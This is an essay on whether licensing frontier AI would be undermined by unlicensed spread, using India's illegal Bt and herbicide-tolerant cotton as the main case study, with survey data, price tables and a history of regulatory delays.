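# Stalled approvals and unlicensed spread: what unapproved GM crops suggest about licensing frontier AI

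## What pre-approval is, and how a technology gets around it

Most products go on sale first, and governments deal with any problems afterwards. A smaller group, including medicines, passenger aircraft and genetically modified (GM) seed, cannot be sold until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved them. Researchers, policymakers and some heads of AI companies have proposed the same requirement for the most capable AI models. One worry about such rules is that people who want the product will not wait for the regulator's decision.

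India had a law against unapproved GM crops and a committee to apply it, but an unapproved cotton spread anyway. In October 2001 government inspectors confirmed that farmers in the state of Gujarat were growing it, on nearly 11,000 acres by the state government's count, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001). The first legal GM cotton was still in trials at the time. The government approved it on 26 March 2002, as Jayaraman reported for SciDev.Net that day. Whether AI models would also spread without approval under a strict licence depends a good deal on what the licence forbids and how easily someone else can copy the product.

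### Testing plus a veto

Under a pre-approval regime, nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has approved it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, after the practice of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under their definition, the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, usually release, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. These two powers reinforce each other. Firms accept the regulator's rules on how to run a trial because they need its approval afterwards, and a firm with more products in development has a reason to stay on good terms with it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI along the lines of aircraft certification, would extend approval to development as well as sale, so a company would need permission before it began to train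 a very large model.

Several weaker kinds of rule can be mistaken for pre-approval. One of them, registration, only puts a seller or a product on a list. Himal Southasian's *Engineered cotton and manufactured consent* explains that anyone in India at the time could sell ordinary seed with only a label on the packet. Navbharat Seeds, the company behind the Gujarat cotton, registered its brand while concealing that the seed was genetically modified, so its product was registered but still illegal.

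Under a reporting duty, a company must tell the government something but need not wait for a reply. California's SB 53 is an example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as setting transparency requirements for AI developers' safety frameworks and for incident reports. The EU's AI Act goes further for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, requiring an assessment of the system against set standards before deployment. Carpenter and Ezell still don't count this as approval regulation, because it lacks the defining link between required experiments and a regulator's decision.

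Liability comes later still, when a court makes the seller pay for harm already done. American drug law shows the difference between acting before a sale and acting after it. A 1906 act let the federal government inspect drugs on the market and remove bad ones, but not block new ones. In 1937 a manufacturer dissolved a common strep drug in a poisonous solvent, checked the result for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and shipped it, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

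The 1938 act also gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug, a limit Congress raised to 180 days in 1962, according to *Certified Safe*. Where a regulator's failure to answer counts as a refusal, an application can go undecided indefinitely. A stalled approval is an application, or a whole class of them, that a regulator, court or government leaves without a final decision for years. Two Indian examples from PRS Legislative Research's *Genetically Modified Crops* show that the delay can come from well outside the body that reviews the test results. The expert committee cleared an insect-resistant brinjal (aubergine) in 2009, but the crop went into a moratorium after a public backlash. Scientists developed a GM mustard in 2002, and it went through regulatory testing from 2008 to 2016. It won a limited environmental release in 2022 but was then challenged in the Supreme Court.

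### From greenhouse to farm, legally and otherwise

Genetic modification here means inserting a gene directly into an organism, often from another species. Bt cotton carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant toxic to bollworms, the caterpillars that do the worst damage to Indian cotton. A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

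A legal GM crop reaches farmers in stages, each with more exposure to the outside world. Biotech Consortium India Limited's *Confined Field Trials of Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024), a guide that the seed industry supported, describes India's current process. Work begins in a laboratory or greenhouse with physical barriers around the plants, then moves to confined field trials. First-level trials may cover no more than one acre per site and 20 acres in total per season for each combination of plant and inserted gene. The second level allows 2.5 acres per site. Cotton trials must be at least 50 metres from other cotton to limit cross-pollination, and staff burn any plant material they do not keep for research. Commercial release is considered only after these trials, and it requires the full risk assessment because nobody can control where the plant goes once it is released.

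One committee reviews the research and small trials. A second, the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (called the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee in 2001), judges wider release, and the environment ministry makes the final decision. For the first legal Bt cotton, this process took about seven years. Down To Earth's *Tracing the roots* (2002) dates permission to import 100 grams of American seed to 1995, the greenhouse trial and first small plot to 1996, and trials at five sites to 1997–98. A Supreme Court case over the trials followed in 1999, and in 2001 the second committee asked for another round of trials. A minister told the Parliament of India that the eventual approval covered three hybrids for three years and required growers to plant a border of non-Bt cotton around each field.

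Pre-approval controls the applicant, but it has much less control over the seed. Seed reproduces, so a farmer who has grown one crop may have the seed to plant the next. Herring (2007), in *Stealth seeds*, found that farmers and traders in India and Brazil saved GM seed, cross-bred it, repackaged it and sold it on, beyond the control of both the regulators and the companies that claimed to own the genes. This is informal diffusion, the spread of a technology through sellers and users who act without the required approval.

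Hybrids make copying harder. Seed companies produce first-generation hybrid seed, called F1, by crossing two inbred parent lines, and the offspring often yield more than either parent. Seed saved from that crop, called F2, does not breed true. Ronald and Adamchuk (2018) describe varied plants, each with an unpredictable mix of the hybrid's genes, which is why most growers who want hybrids buy new seed every year. F2 seed is inferior but still grows, and when the Indian committee ordered Gujarat to stop farmers replanting the illegal cotton, it named both generations. Anyone who holds the parent lines can also keep producing new F1 seed indefinitely.

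### Weights and hosted access

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

Most users have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet, through an app or from their own software, while the developer or its cloud partner keeps the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, correct a fault for everybody at once, or cut a customer off. This makes the server a chokepoint, a step in supply that few actors control and where a government can therefore enforce a rule. Cotton seed has no such chokepoint once it is in the shops.

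The comparison with seed is much closer for open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can copy, modify, host or pass on downloaded weights without the developer seeing. Hosting sites can take a model down, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues think takedowns deter many casual users, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. Weights are easier to copy than hybrid cotton because every copy of a file works as well as the first. They are harder to use, though, since the largest models need expensive hardware, while a farmer already has a field.

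Closed weights could get out through theft or a leak. Someone with only hosted access to a model could also reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This produces an imitation without copying the weights, much as F2 seed keeps part of what made the hybrid worth buying.

### Evasion, substitution and relocation

When a regulator blocks a product that people want, they may use it anyway, switch to something else, or go where the rule does not apply. People arguing about licensing AI tend to group these responses together as "it won't work", though they affect safety differently and a government could do different things about each.

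Evasion is use of the unapproved or blocked product itself. American e-cigarettes are a large and ordinary example. According to GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, more than 6,000 types are on sale in the United States and the FDA has approved 39. Leakage, the share of all use that takes place outside the approved channel, depends on the unit used to measure it. Ali, Mahoney and Marynak put unauthorised products at 69.4% of e-cigarette sales by value in December 2025. Counted by barcode, the share was about 97% (4,421 of 4,567). Customers concentrate on a few authorised brands, so the barcode count overstates how much of what people buy is unauthorised.

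It also means little where no approved version exists, because almost all use is then leakage by definition, whether it covers one field or a million, so scale has to be considered separately. Developers can evade approval as well as customers. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment by the AI developer, for instance inside its own company, as the first difficulty.

Substitution is a lawful switch to another product that the regime does not cover. Someone who cannot get a medicine may take a nutritional supplement instead, which Carpenter and Ezell place at the margins of the regulated drug market. In farming, India exempts gene-edited crops from the biosafety assessment that GM crops must pass, so a breeder who can get the desired trait by editing can avoid that assessment. Substitution adds nothing to leakage, but it can still defeat the purpose of a rule if the substitute is about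 as risky as the original product. For AI, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model that the licence does not cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best of these only several months behind the closed frontier, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year.

Relocation moves development or use to a country where the rule does not apply. Geier (2015), in *There's another major twist in Amazon's drone saga*, reported that Amazon began pressing US regulators for permission to test a delivery drone in July 2014 and got it the following March, when newer models had already made the approved one obsolete. Canada licensed the company's whole fleet of prototypes in three weeks, according to IBTimes UK, and Fortune (2015) found Amazon's engineers at work in British Columbia. Amazon moved its testing abroad, but the American rule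 still governed flights over American houses. By contrast, users at home can reach an AI model hosted abroad over the internet unless someone blocks the connection.

Carpenter and Ezell expect that countries with laxer rules might well attract AI laboratories and data centres. They also give a reason to think this is not inevitable. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA, but over time they tightened their requirements towards the American standard.

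### What to ask of each case

People who gain from ignoring an approval rule may not know they are ignoring it. One Gujarat farmer told Bunsha, in *A can of boll worms*, that a shopkeeper had recommended the new seed and that he learned what it was from the television news. It would be odd to call the farmer an evader, but the seller may have been one.

Copying also makes pre-approval harder to enforce, because a government that could have policed a single developer has to police thousands of users once each of them can make more of the product.

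Ease of detection varies just as widely. Inspectors in Gujarat had to run genetic tests on plant samples to identify the illegal seed, which Himal Southasian reports had been in fields since 1999, about two years before the authorities noticed. Unlicensed medicines are harder to sell openly, because insurers help enforce the rules by generally paying only for recognised products from recognised providers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies supplying computing power could play a similar role for AI, since a frontier training run is too big to hide easily from the data centre's owner.

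Authorities may punish the developer, the seller or the user, but they often punish very few of them. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) said it would concentrate on the "most deceptive and dangerous products" and the worst offenders in the illicit nicotine market. That is probably sensible with thousands of illegal products on sale, but it also signals to ordinary sellers that they are unlikely to be punished.

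The delay's own contribution is the hardest thing to establish, because illegal use during a stalled approval may have other causes. In Gujarat the seed was apparently on sale before the legal developer applied for commercial clearance in June 2001, so slow handling of that application cannot have started the trade, though the years of trials before the application may have helped. Price is another possible cause. Herring's *Opposition to transgenic technologies* (2008) observes that farmers in poor countries have turned to grey-market seed when legal seed was too expensive as well as when it was too highly regulated. One useful check is whether buyers stay with the illegal product once a legal one is on sale. If they do, the delay was not their main reason for using it.

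The seed cases are a biased sample because they came to light through leaks of the seed. A crop that sits in a regulator's files for ten years while nobody plants it makes no headlines, so a collection of famous failures makes failure look normal. Records can also understate the spread. Herring noted that a standard database of GM crops did not list Thailand, Pakistan or Vietnam, although farmers there grew such crops widely. These cases show how a technology can get past a regulator, but estimating how often it happens would also require counting the licensed technologies that stayed within the rules.

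## Bt cotton in Gujarat: unapproved seed before and after the legal release

Navbharat Seeds sold its illegal cotton openly for three seasons before the government found out. The company, run by a plant breeder named D. B. Desai, registered the hybrid with Gujarat's agriculture department in 1998 as an ordinary variety called Navbharat 151. *Illegal Bt cotton in Gujarat, India* (Kalshian, 2001) reports that a 450-gram packet, roughly enough for an acre, had a list price of Rs 550, but that strong demand pushed the real price to between Rs 800 and Rs 1,200. Regular hybrids cost Rs 200 to 250, so farmers were paying at least three times the usual price.

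Over the same years Mahyco, India's largest seed company, was seeking official approval for its own Bt cotton, which used a gene from the American company Monsanto. Biosafety tests began in 1997, and Mahyco was still running trials in the summer of 2001, when bollworms destroyed whole fields in Gujarat but left Navbharat 151 standing. Mother Jones' *Biotech's Black Market* reports that Mahyco grew suspicious, tested some of the surviving cotton and found the Bt gene before government inspectors did. The environment ministry then bought a packet of the seed and sent it to Delhi University, which confirmed the result. On 8 October two government scientists visited fields near Ahmedabad, some of which had placards naming the variety.

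Ten days later the national approval committee ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn the standing crop, burn the harvested cotton and seed, and destroy the company's breeding lines. It also told the state to work out compensation. Gujarat's environment secretary replied that growers had already picked the fields twice and that the order would be hard to carry out. On 31 October, according to the Press Information Bureau, the committee decided instead that the state would buy the rest of the cotton at the official support price, destroy the seed, store the fibre, and clear the fields only after the last picking.

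Gujarat carried out little of even this. Mother Jones reports that the state dropped the recall early in 2002 because of the cost of reimbursing farmers. Sharad Joshi, who led a powerful farmers' association, had rallied tens of thousands of people in three states and planned to send groups of 100 women to each village to keep the police out of the cotton fields. Scoones (2003), in *Regulatory manoeuvres*, writes that some cotton was burned in front of the press, after which officials did not pursue the matter.

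The committee approved Mahyco's three hybrids in March 2002, a day after a farmers' rally for deregulation. Herring (2007), in *Whose Numbers Count?*, calls the decision largely a fait accompli, because the governments of Gujarat and Maharashtra had already agreed to the farmers' demands. That may overstate the effect of the illegal crop, since the government's agricultural research council had reported favourably on the extra trials of 2001 and approval might have come that spring anyway.

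The government barred Navbharat from the cotton seed business and brought criminal charges against Desai. To convict him, prosecutors would have to show that he knew about the gene. The defence was that pollen from a Monsanto test plot had accidentally carried it into the breeding stock. Monsanto could not sue over its patent, since Indian law did not then protect seeds. Four years later, in an interview for India Environment Portal's *Unfair ban* (2006), the company still denied that it had developed a GM variety. It had also petitioned the Gujarat High Court for protection against the committee's orders. Navbharat's seed remained in circulation after the company left the cotton business.

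### The illegal area grew fiftyfold after approval

*The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2012) compares the legal and illegal areas. The last column here is calculated from its figures.

| Year | Legal Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal share of all Bt cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 57% |
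| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 31% |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 2008 | 7.6 | no estimate | – |

The legal areas come from an organisation that tracks GM planting worldwide. The illegal areas are the researchers' estimates, based on seed-industry representatives, trade publications and newspapers, so they are much less reliable. A rough check comes from *Local and Global Elites Join Hands* (Shah 2005), which cites an estimate that producers in Gujarat made 6 million packets of illegal seed in 2004–05. At one packet per acre, that would plant 2.4 million hectares, not far from the table's 2.0 million for 2005.

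Illegal Bt cotton kept spreading after the government approved Bt cotton. Gujarat counted 11,000 acres (about 4,500 hectares) in 2001. Four years later, illegal cotton covered 2 million hectares, between a fifth and a quarter of all the cotton in India. The spread is often blamed on delayed approval. *Illegal seeds overtake India's cotton fields* (Jayaraman, 2004) opens with the line "Farmers are too impatient to wait for government approval," but by then farmers had been able to buy approved Bt cotton for three planting seasons. If impatience had been the main cause, the illegal trade should have shrunk once farmers could buy legal seed.

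Some later buyers knew their seed was illegal, though the Gujarat farmer who learned about his from television seems not to have known when he bought it. BioSpectrum's *Illegal Bt-Cotton is everywhere*, a report on the 2003–04 season, describes farmers who gave invented names for their seed because they knew buying it was a punishable offence.

The 2002 approval did not end the wait for all growers, because it covered only three named hybrids in southern, western and central India. According to *GM Cotton in Gujarat* (Iyengar and Lalitha, 2007), the committee refused clearance for the northern states in April 2003 and did not clear another company's hybrid until May 2004. Growers in Punjab therefore had no legal way to get Bt cotton in 2003, and illegal seed turned up there. Delay is a reasonable explanation for the illegal seed in Punjab but a weaker one for Gujarat, where all three hybrids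 were legal and where most of the illegal cotton grew.

The years of trials may have given the illegal trade time to win customers and spread its breeding stock, but a faster regulator could hardly have stopped it from starting. To get ahead of Navbharat 151, the committee would have had to approve the legal seed within about a year of its first biosafety tests. The government had an earlier chance when Monsanto approached it in 1990, but Scoones reports that it turned the company down in 1993 because the fee was too high.

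### A licence that created a monopoly

Price is an obvious alternative explanation for the faster spread of illegal seed, and Herring thinks it was the main reason. The legal seed went on sale at Rs 1,600 a packet, about four times the price of an ordinary hybrid, although Ramaswami and colleagues note that it cost no more to produce. In 2005, Herring found that a packet of legal seed in Gujarat cost Rs 1,450 to 1,800, locally made illegal seed Rs 300 to 500, and illegal F2 seed Rs 10.

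The seller could charge so much because it had no legal competitor. Until 2006, the only legal source of a Bt gene for cotton in India was Mahyco Monsanto Biotech, a joint venture owned equally by Mahyco and Monsanto. It held no Indian patent on the gene, but the approval process protected it. The committee approved each combination of gene and hybrid separately and was unlikely to accept one that used the gene without the company's permission. Ramaswami and colleagues heard that the committee had turned away a leading seed company that tried. A rival with its own gene faced years of testing and high costs. Mahyco Monsanto had spent about $1.8 million before approval, and Bayer gave up on a GM mustard after spending $4–5 million.

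Regulation and price are difficult to treat as competing causes, because a biosafety rule had given one company something close to a patent, and the company priced its seed accordingly. But price cannot explain how the trade in unapproved seed began, because no legal Bt seed was on sale when farmers first paid up to Rs 1,200 for Navbharat's.

### What 160 growers planted and what they would pay

In April and May 2004 Ramaswami and colleagues surveyed 160 cotton growers in four districts of Gujarat about the season that had just ended. They randomly chose four sub-districts in each district, two villages in each sub-district and five growers in each village. Non-Bt cotton covered 45% of the growers' cotton area, legal Bt cotton 12% and illegal Bt cotton 43%. F2 seed of Navbharat 151 alone covered about 20%. Among growers who planted any Bt cotton, 71% planted only illegal seed.

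| Averages per acre | Non-Bt hybrid | Legal Bt | Illegal F1 Bt | Illegal F2 Bt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed cost (rupees) | 609 | 1,489 | 1,148 | 492 |
| Sprays against bollworms | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| All pesticide sprays | 12.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| Yield (kg) | 653 | 999 | 1,148 | 734 |

Illegal F1 seed was cheaper than the legal seed and performed at least as well. Even F2 seed cost less than ordinary hybrid seed, needed fewer sprays and yielded about 12% more.

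The evidence comes from only one season, and the Bt plants may have been bred from better parent plants, which could have raised yields regardless of the added gene. However, the yield differences remained after the researchers controlled for land quality, inputs and location. The advantage of illegal F1 seed over legal seed is the least certain of these results. Iyengar and Lalitha report on 410 growers from the 2002–03 season, and the two kinds of seed had such similar yields that illegal seed was ahead on one average and legal seed on another.

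The researchers also asked what growers would pay for a packet of seed for the next season. For legal seed, they started at the actual price of Rs 1,600 and, if a grower refused, offered a random price between Rs 1,000 and Rs 1,500. For illegal F1 seed, they started at a random price between Rs 900 and Rs 1,500, then went up to Rs 1,600 after a yes or down to Rs 800 after a no. From the answers, they estimated that growers would pay an average of Rs 778 for legal seed and Rs 3,050 for illegal seed.

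The second figure is nearly twice the highest price quoted to anyone in the survey. It comes from a statistical model in which a grower's willingness to pay is W = bx + e. Here x is the grower's known characteristics, such as farm size and irrigation, b is the weight given to each, and e is everything unobserved. The researchers assumed that e follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The chance that a grower accepts a price p is therefore 1 − Φ((p − bx)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. They found the values of b and σ that best fitted the survey answers and used them to predict each grower's W.

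For illegal seed, 101 of 157 growers said yes at Rs 1,600. The survey can't distinguish a grower who would have stopped at Rs 1,700 from one who would have gone to Rs 5,000, so the estimate relies on an assumed bell curve above Rs 1,600. When the researchers used only each grower's first answer, the average fell to Rs 1,975. The estimate for legal seed has the same problem at low prices, since 101 of 158 growers refused every price they were offered, and none was offered less than Rs 1,000.

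The raw answers are more useful than either average. At Rs 1,600 a packet, 26% of growers said they would buy the legal seed and 64% said they would buy the illegal seed. The questions were hypothetical, and some growers may have taken the question about illegal seed as asking which seed they preferred, because they knew Rs 1,600 as the legal price. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many growers would have chosen illegal seed even at the same price.

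That points to the plants themselves. Illegal breeders had crossed Navbharat's Bt parent with many different female lines, often producing hybrids that suited local conditions, while the legal company had only three hybrids. Farmers told the researchers that only one of those three did well. Shah describes a Gujarat government committee that found 35% to 100% of one legal hybrid drying up early in the fields it visited, although the state's seed producers had requested the inquiry and had an interest in the result. Every new cross needed separate approval, and this rule limited the range of legal hybrids while the illegal range grew. In Gujarat, the rule probably did more to keep the illegal trade going than the long wait for the first approval.

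### Could anyone have policed it?

Herring argued in *Stealth seeds* that nobody could control the trade. He quoted a government official who said that control was impossible on such a scale and that inspectors became targets when they went into the fields. Ramaswami and colleagues accept that no government could punish millions of growers, but reply that most growers were not making the seed.

Workers produce F1 cotton seed by hand. Because cotton mostly pollinates itself, they must remove the male parts from every flower bud on the female line and then apply pollen from the other line. This work takes about ten times the labour and five times the capital of an ordinary cotton crop. Seed companies usually supply the parent lines to skilled growers under contract and buy back the crop. Illegal producers worked in much the same way, through a loose network of seed companies, agents and growers,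 many of whom had once grown seed for Navbharat.

Seed plots were a promising chokepoint because they covered relatively little land. Shah found that an acre of seed plot produced between 100 and 300 kg of seed, enough for roughly 220 to 670 acres of cotton. The 6 million illegal packets of 2004–05 came from an estimated 20,000 acres of seed plots. Inspectors would have had to find only those plots, each worked by hand by a large crew, rather than check millions of acres of ordinary fields. The price of illegal F1 seed also suggests that only a limited number of people could supply it. It cost nearly twice as much per acre as an ordinary hybrid, and competition would have lowered the price if any farmer could have made the seed.

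Farmers had ways around the chokepoint. The anthropologist Glenn Stone, quoted in Salon (2007), wrote that some were maintaining inbred lines and making their own hybrids. Shah found the Bt parent seed on sale in the market. F2 seed, which needs no parent lines, covered nearly half the illegal area in the survey. But F2 seed comes from an F1 crop and gets worse with each further generation, so shutting down F1 production would soon have depleted the F2 supply. The best time to act was probably October 2001, before the parent lines had spread so widely, so the committee's order to destroy those lines looks more important than its order to burn the fields.

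### Why Gujarat left it alone

The national government wrote the biosafety rules, but the states had to enforce them. Gujarat could raid seed dealers and inspect and seize their stock. The law exempted exchange between farmers, so sellers handed over loose seed in unsealed packets without a receipt and called it exchange. The practice also let the state claim it did not know how much illegal seed was in circulation. In June 2003 the committee took up reports of illegal seed production with Gujarat's chief secretary. According to the Press Information Bureau's *GEAC GIVES ITS APPROVAL FOR LARGESCALE TRIAL OF RCH 2 Bt COTTON*, the committee was still asking states at that meeting to set up the local biosafety committees that were supposed to monitor GM crops.

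Ramaswami and colleagues think the state tolerated the unapproved seed because enforcement would have been unpopular and would have gained the state very little. Farmers were making money from the seed. It carried the same gene as the legal hybrids, which had passed years of tests, so officials had little reason to fear a disaster. Much of the benefit of a crackdown would have gone to a company half owned by Monsanto.

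Gujarat also had nearly half of India's cotton seed acreage, and its seed producers were well organised. In 2001 the state's seed producers' association asked the government to uproot Navbharat's crop, warning of contamination and harm to health. By 2005, Shah reports, the association was asking the government to legalise the seed. At one meeting the researchers attended, producers spoke of their ties to politicians. They complained about occasional raids and arrests, but understood that the state could not openly support an illegal business.

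Neighbouring Maharashtra also grew a lot of cotton, yet illegal seed did not spread widely there. Maharashtra had no hybrid seed industry, which fits the argument, but it was also home to Mahyco Monsanto Biotech, and one comparison is not enough to tell how much each factor mattered. The conflict of interest is general in any case. A government promises exclusive sales to encourage a company to invest in a new product, but once the product exists and is popular, the government has little to gain from enforcing the promise.

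### Cheaper legal seed

In 2006 Andhra Pradesh declared the price of legal Bt seed anti-competitive and imposed a ceiling that halved it. Other states followed, and Herring reports a typical price of about Rs 750 a packet afterwards. In 2006 the area planted with illegal seed shrank for the first time, from 2.0 to 1.7 million hectares, while the legal area almost tripled, so the illegal share of Bt cotton fell from 61% to 31%.

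The timing fits the price explanation well, but price was not the only thing that changed. Legal planting had already more than doubled the year before, at the old price. The number of approved hybrids was also rising quickly, from three in 2003 to 58 by June 2006, and the committee approved 49 more on one day in 2007. Growers could now get legal seed that was both cheaper and better suited to their land, and the national figures are not enough to tell which mattered more.

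The illegal trade lasted longer in Gujarat. A survey of 200 growers there found illegal seed on 60% of their cotton area in 2007, after the price had come down. By 2009 more than 65% of the state's cotton farmers had chosen Bollgard II, according to a company statement in GMWatch's *Monsanto admits bollworm resistance in Indian cotton*. Bollgard II was a newer legal seed with two Bt proteins, while the seeds descended from Navbharat's had only one. An unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton later spread in India, with no legal version to compete against it.

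### Did the illegal seed do any harm?

The approval committee warned in 2001 that nobody had tested Navbharat's cotton for safety. The gene turned out to be the one in the legal hybrids, so Ramaswami and colleagues see no obvious harm to people or the environment. Growers in their survey who used illegal seed also sprayed less than those who planted ordinary hybrids. This outcome was partly luck, because neither the buyers nor the regulator knew what was in Navbharat 151 when it went on sale, and a less familiar gene could have spread through the same shops.

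The more serious worry is that bollworms will become resistant to the toxin. F2 plants vary in how much toxin they produce, and a plant that produces too little lets the hardier bollworms survive and breed. The 2002 approval required a border of non-Bt cotton, called a refuge, which slows resistance by letting susceptible insects survive and mate with the resistant ones. Legal packets came with 120 grams of non-Bt seed to plant as a refuge. Iyengar and Lalitha found that 81% of legal growers who answered kept a refuge, whereas Ramaswami and colleagues found that hardly any did. Both surveys found almost no refuges around illegal cotton.

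In 2010 Monsanto confirmed that pink bollworms in four districts of Gujarat were resistant to the single Bt protein in its first-generation seed, according to Cotton Grower's *Monsanto Reports Survival of Pink Bollworm in Bollgard Cotton in India*. The company listed the early use of unapproved seed and a shortage of refuges as possible causes. Farmers in those districts had planted illegal Bt cotton since 1998, according to DNA's *‘Resistant’ Bt Cotton gives away to pest in Gujarat*.

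Monsanto stood to gain from blaming its illegal competitors and from announcing that its older product was failing. Down To Earth reported that scientists at the government's cotton institute dismissed the announcement as a gimmick to sell the more expensive Bollgard II. Later crop failures in western India showed that the resistance was real, but not what caused it. Illegal seed is a plausible contributor because it covered so much of Gujarat, but legal growers who didn't plant refuges would have had the same effect.

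Ramaswami and colleagues proposed putting Navbharat's seed and its variants through official biosafety evaluation and compensating the gene's developers from public funds. Farmers would have kept hybrids that suited them, and the regulator could have checked how much toxin the plants produced.

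## Herbicide-tolerant cotton in India: an approval that never came

Indian farmers now grow unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton on about a quarter of the country's cotton land. The plant combines the two Bt proteins of Bollgard II, the newer legal cotton, with a gene that lets it survive glyphosate. According to BQ Prime's late-2022 account, *Despite Knocks And Shocks, Mahyco Reapplies 'In Good Faith'*, Monsanto developed the plant, and the safety data come from Indian trials in 2008, 2009 and 2012. India has neither approved the crop nor finally refused it.

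### A queue that stopped in 2010

In 2010, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, banned the release of Mahyco's insect-resistant Bt brinjal, although the expert committee had backed it. Bangladesh approved the crop three years later, using Indian safety data, but India still has not approved it.

The developer of herbicide-tolerant cotton withdrew it from the approval process. Mahyco and Monsanto's joint venture sought approval in 2015, according to Down To Earth's *Silent spread*. That year, the agriculture ministry imposed controls on cotton seed prices and royalties. In May 2016 the ministry ordered owners of plant traits to license them to any government-certified seed company. It also cut the royalty on Bollgard II from Rs 183 to Rs 49, with further cuts that would eventually take it to zero. Five days later, after protests from research companies, the ministry turned the order into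 a draft for consultation. Mahyco still withdrew its application that year, telling the approval committee in a July letter that the plan to make it share its traits had "alarmed us".

Cheaper legal seed probably helped to shrink the illegal Bt trade after 2006. Ten years later, a harsher policy to lower seed prices drove away Mahyco, the company that could have supplied the next legal product. Mahyco turned to Africa and had cut its Indian research budget by 70% by 2018.

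Accounts of what happened next disagree. Down To Earth reported that Bayer, which bought Monsanto, resubmitted the application in 2021. BQ Prime reported that the committee took up a new application from Mahyco on 27 July 2022, and the seed industry now gives 2024 as the year Mahyco applied. An October 2022 article on a pro-biotechnology website described only a favourable report from a sub-committee, although its headline was *India approves first genetically-modified crops in 20 years*. By June 2023 the full committee wanted a new dossier on how well the cotton controlled pests and a new socio-economic analysis, according to Business Standard's *Bt cotton approval delayed as regulator seeks fresh inputs from developer*.

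GM mustard got further through the approval process than herbicide-tolerant cotton. The committee cleared it for environmental release on 18 October 2022 and the government agreed a week later, but opponents went to the Supreme Court, which halted planting in November. The mustard carries a gene for herbicide tolerance, which the government said it had approved for making hybrids, not for weed control.

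In July 2024 the two judges in *Gene Campaign & Another versus Union of India & Others* (2024) disagreed about whether the mustard approval was lawful. Justice B. V. Nagarathna found that it violated the precautionary principle, which calls for caution where serious harm is possible and the evidence is incomplete. According to the Supreme Court of India's (2024) summary of her opinion, officials had never determined whether the mustard was a herbicide-tolerant crop or, if it was, what risks it posed. Justice Sanjay Karol would have let the field trials continue, and held that a ban on herbicide-tolerant crops was a policy question for the government. He also lamented that the case had taken 20 years. Both judges sent the mustard approval to a new bench and ordered the government to write a national policy on GM crops, with a consultation preferably within four months. Down To Earth reported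 a year later that the policy was still pending.

The litigation has given ministers a reason not to answer questions about cotton. When members of parliament asked in February 2025 why herbicide-tolerant seed was delayed and when it might be approved, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare replied only that the release of GM crops was before the Supreme Court (*HTBT. Seeds*, 2025). But the judges had referred only the mustard approval for rehearing, so the court case at best partly explains the delay to cotton.

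A panel of ministers began reviewing GM food crops, mustard in particular, in February 2026. At the start of December the government was still undecided and Bt cotton remained the only GM crop farmers could legally grow, according to ChinaTechNews' *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026). In June a farmers' union, the Bharatiya Kisan Sangh, had demanded that the government withdraw even Bt cotton, according to Organiser's *Bharatiya Kisan Sangh demands centre to de-notify BT Cotton* (2026).

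### From a few mills in Gujarat to a quarter of the crop

Illegal planting began before the 2016 withdrawal. In 2009 the campaign site GMWatch relayed reports that Gujarat had confiscated herbicide-tolerant cotton from ginning mills (*Illegal GM cotton spreading in India*). In SciDev.Net's *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton* (2021), dealers said growers in Gujarat had been planting it commercially for more than a decade.

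By 2017 the illegal seed trade was large. An October 2017 editorial in Business Standard, *Seedy growth*, gave a market estimate of more than 3.5 million packets and nearly a million growers. A government inspection committee estimated that the seed covered 15% of the cotton area in Maharashtra, Gujarat, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh that year, and 5% in Punjab. An official of the National Seed Association of India, which represents seed producers, told SciDev.Net that sales rose from 3 million packets in 2020 to at least 7.5 million in 2021. In 2022 a press report put the illegal seed at nearly a fifth of the GM cotton seed market, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *With India dragging its feet on approving insect resistant Bt GMO corn* (2022).

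The newest estimate, from October 2026, comes from the South Asia Biotechnology Centre, which surveyed farmers, studied supply chains and tested plants in 16 districts of four states. The centre estimated that illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton covered 6.5 to 7.2 million acres (2.6 to 2.9 million hectares) in 2025–26, or 24–30% of India's cotton area, according to Business Standard's *Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026). Sales of the illegal seed came to 12.5 million packets, in a total cotton seed market of 55 million.

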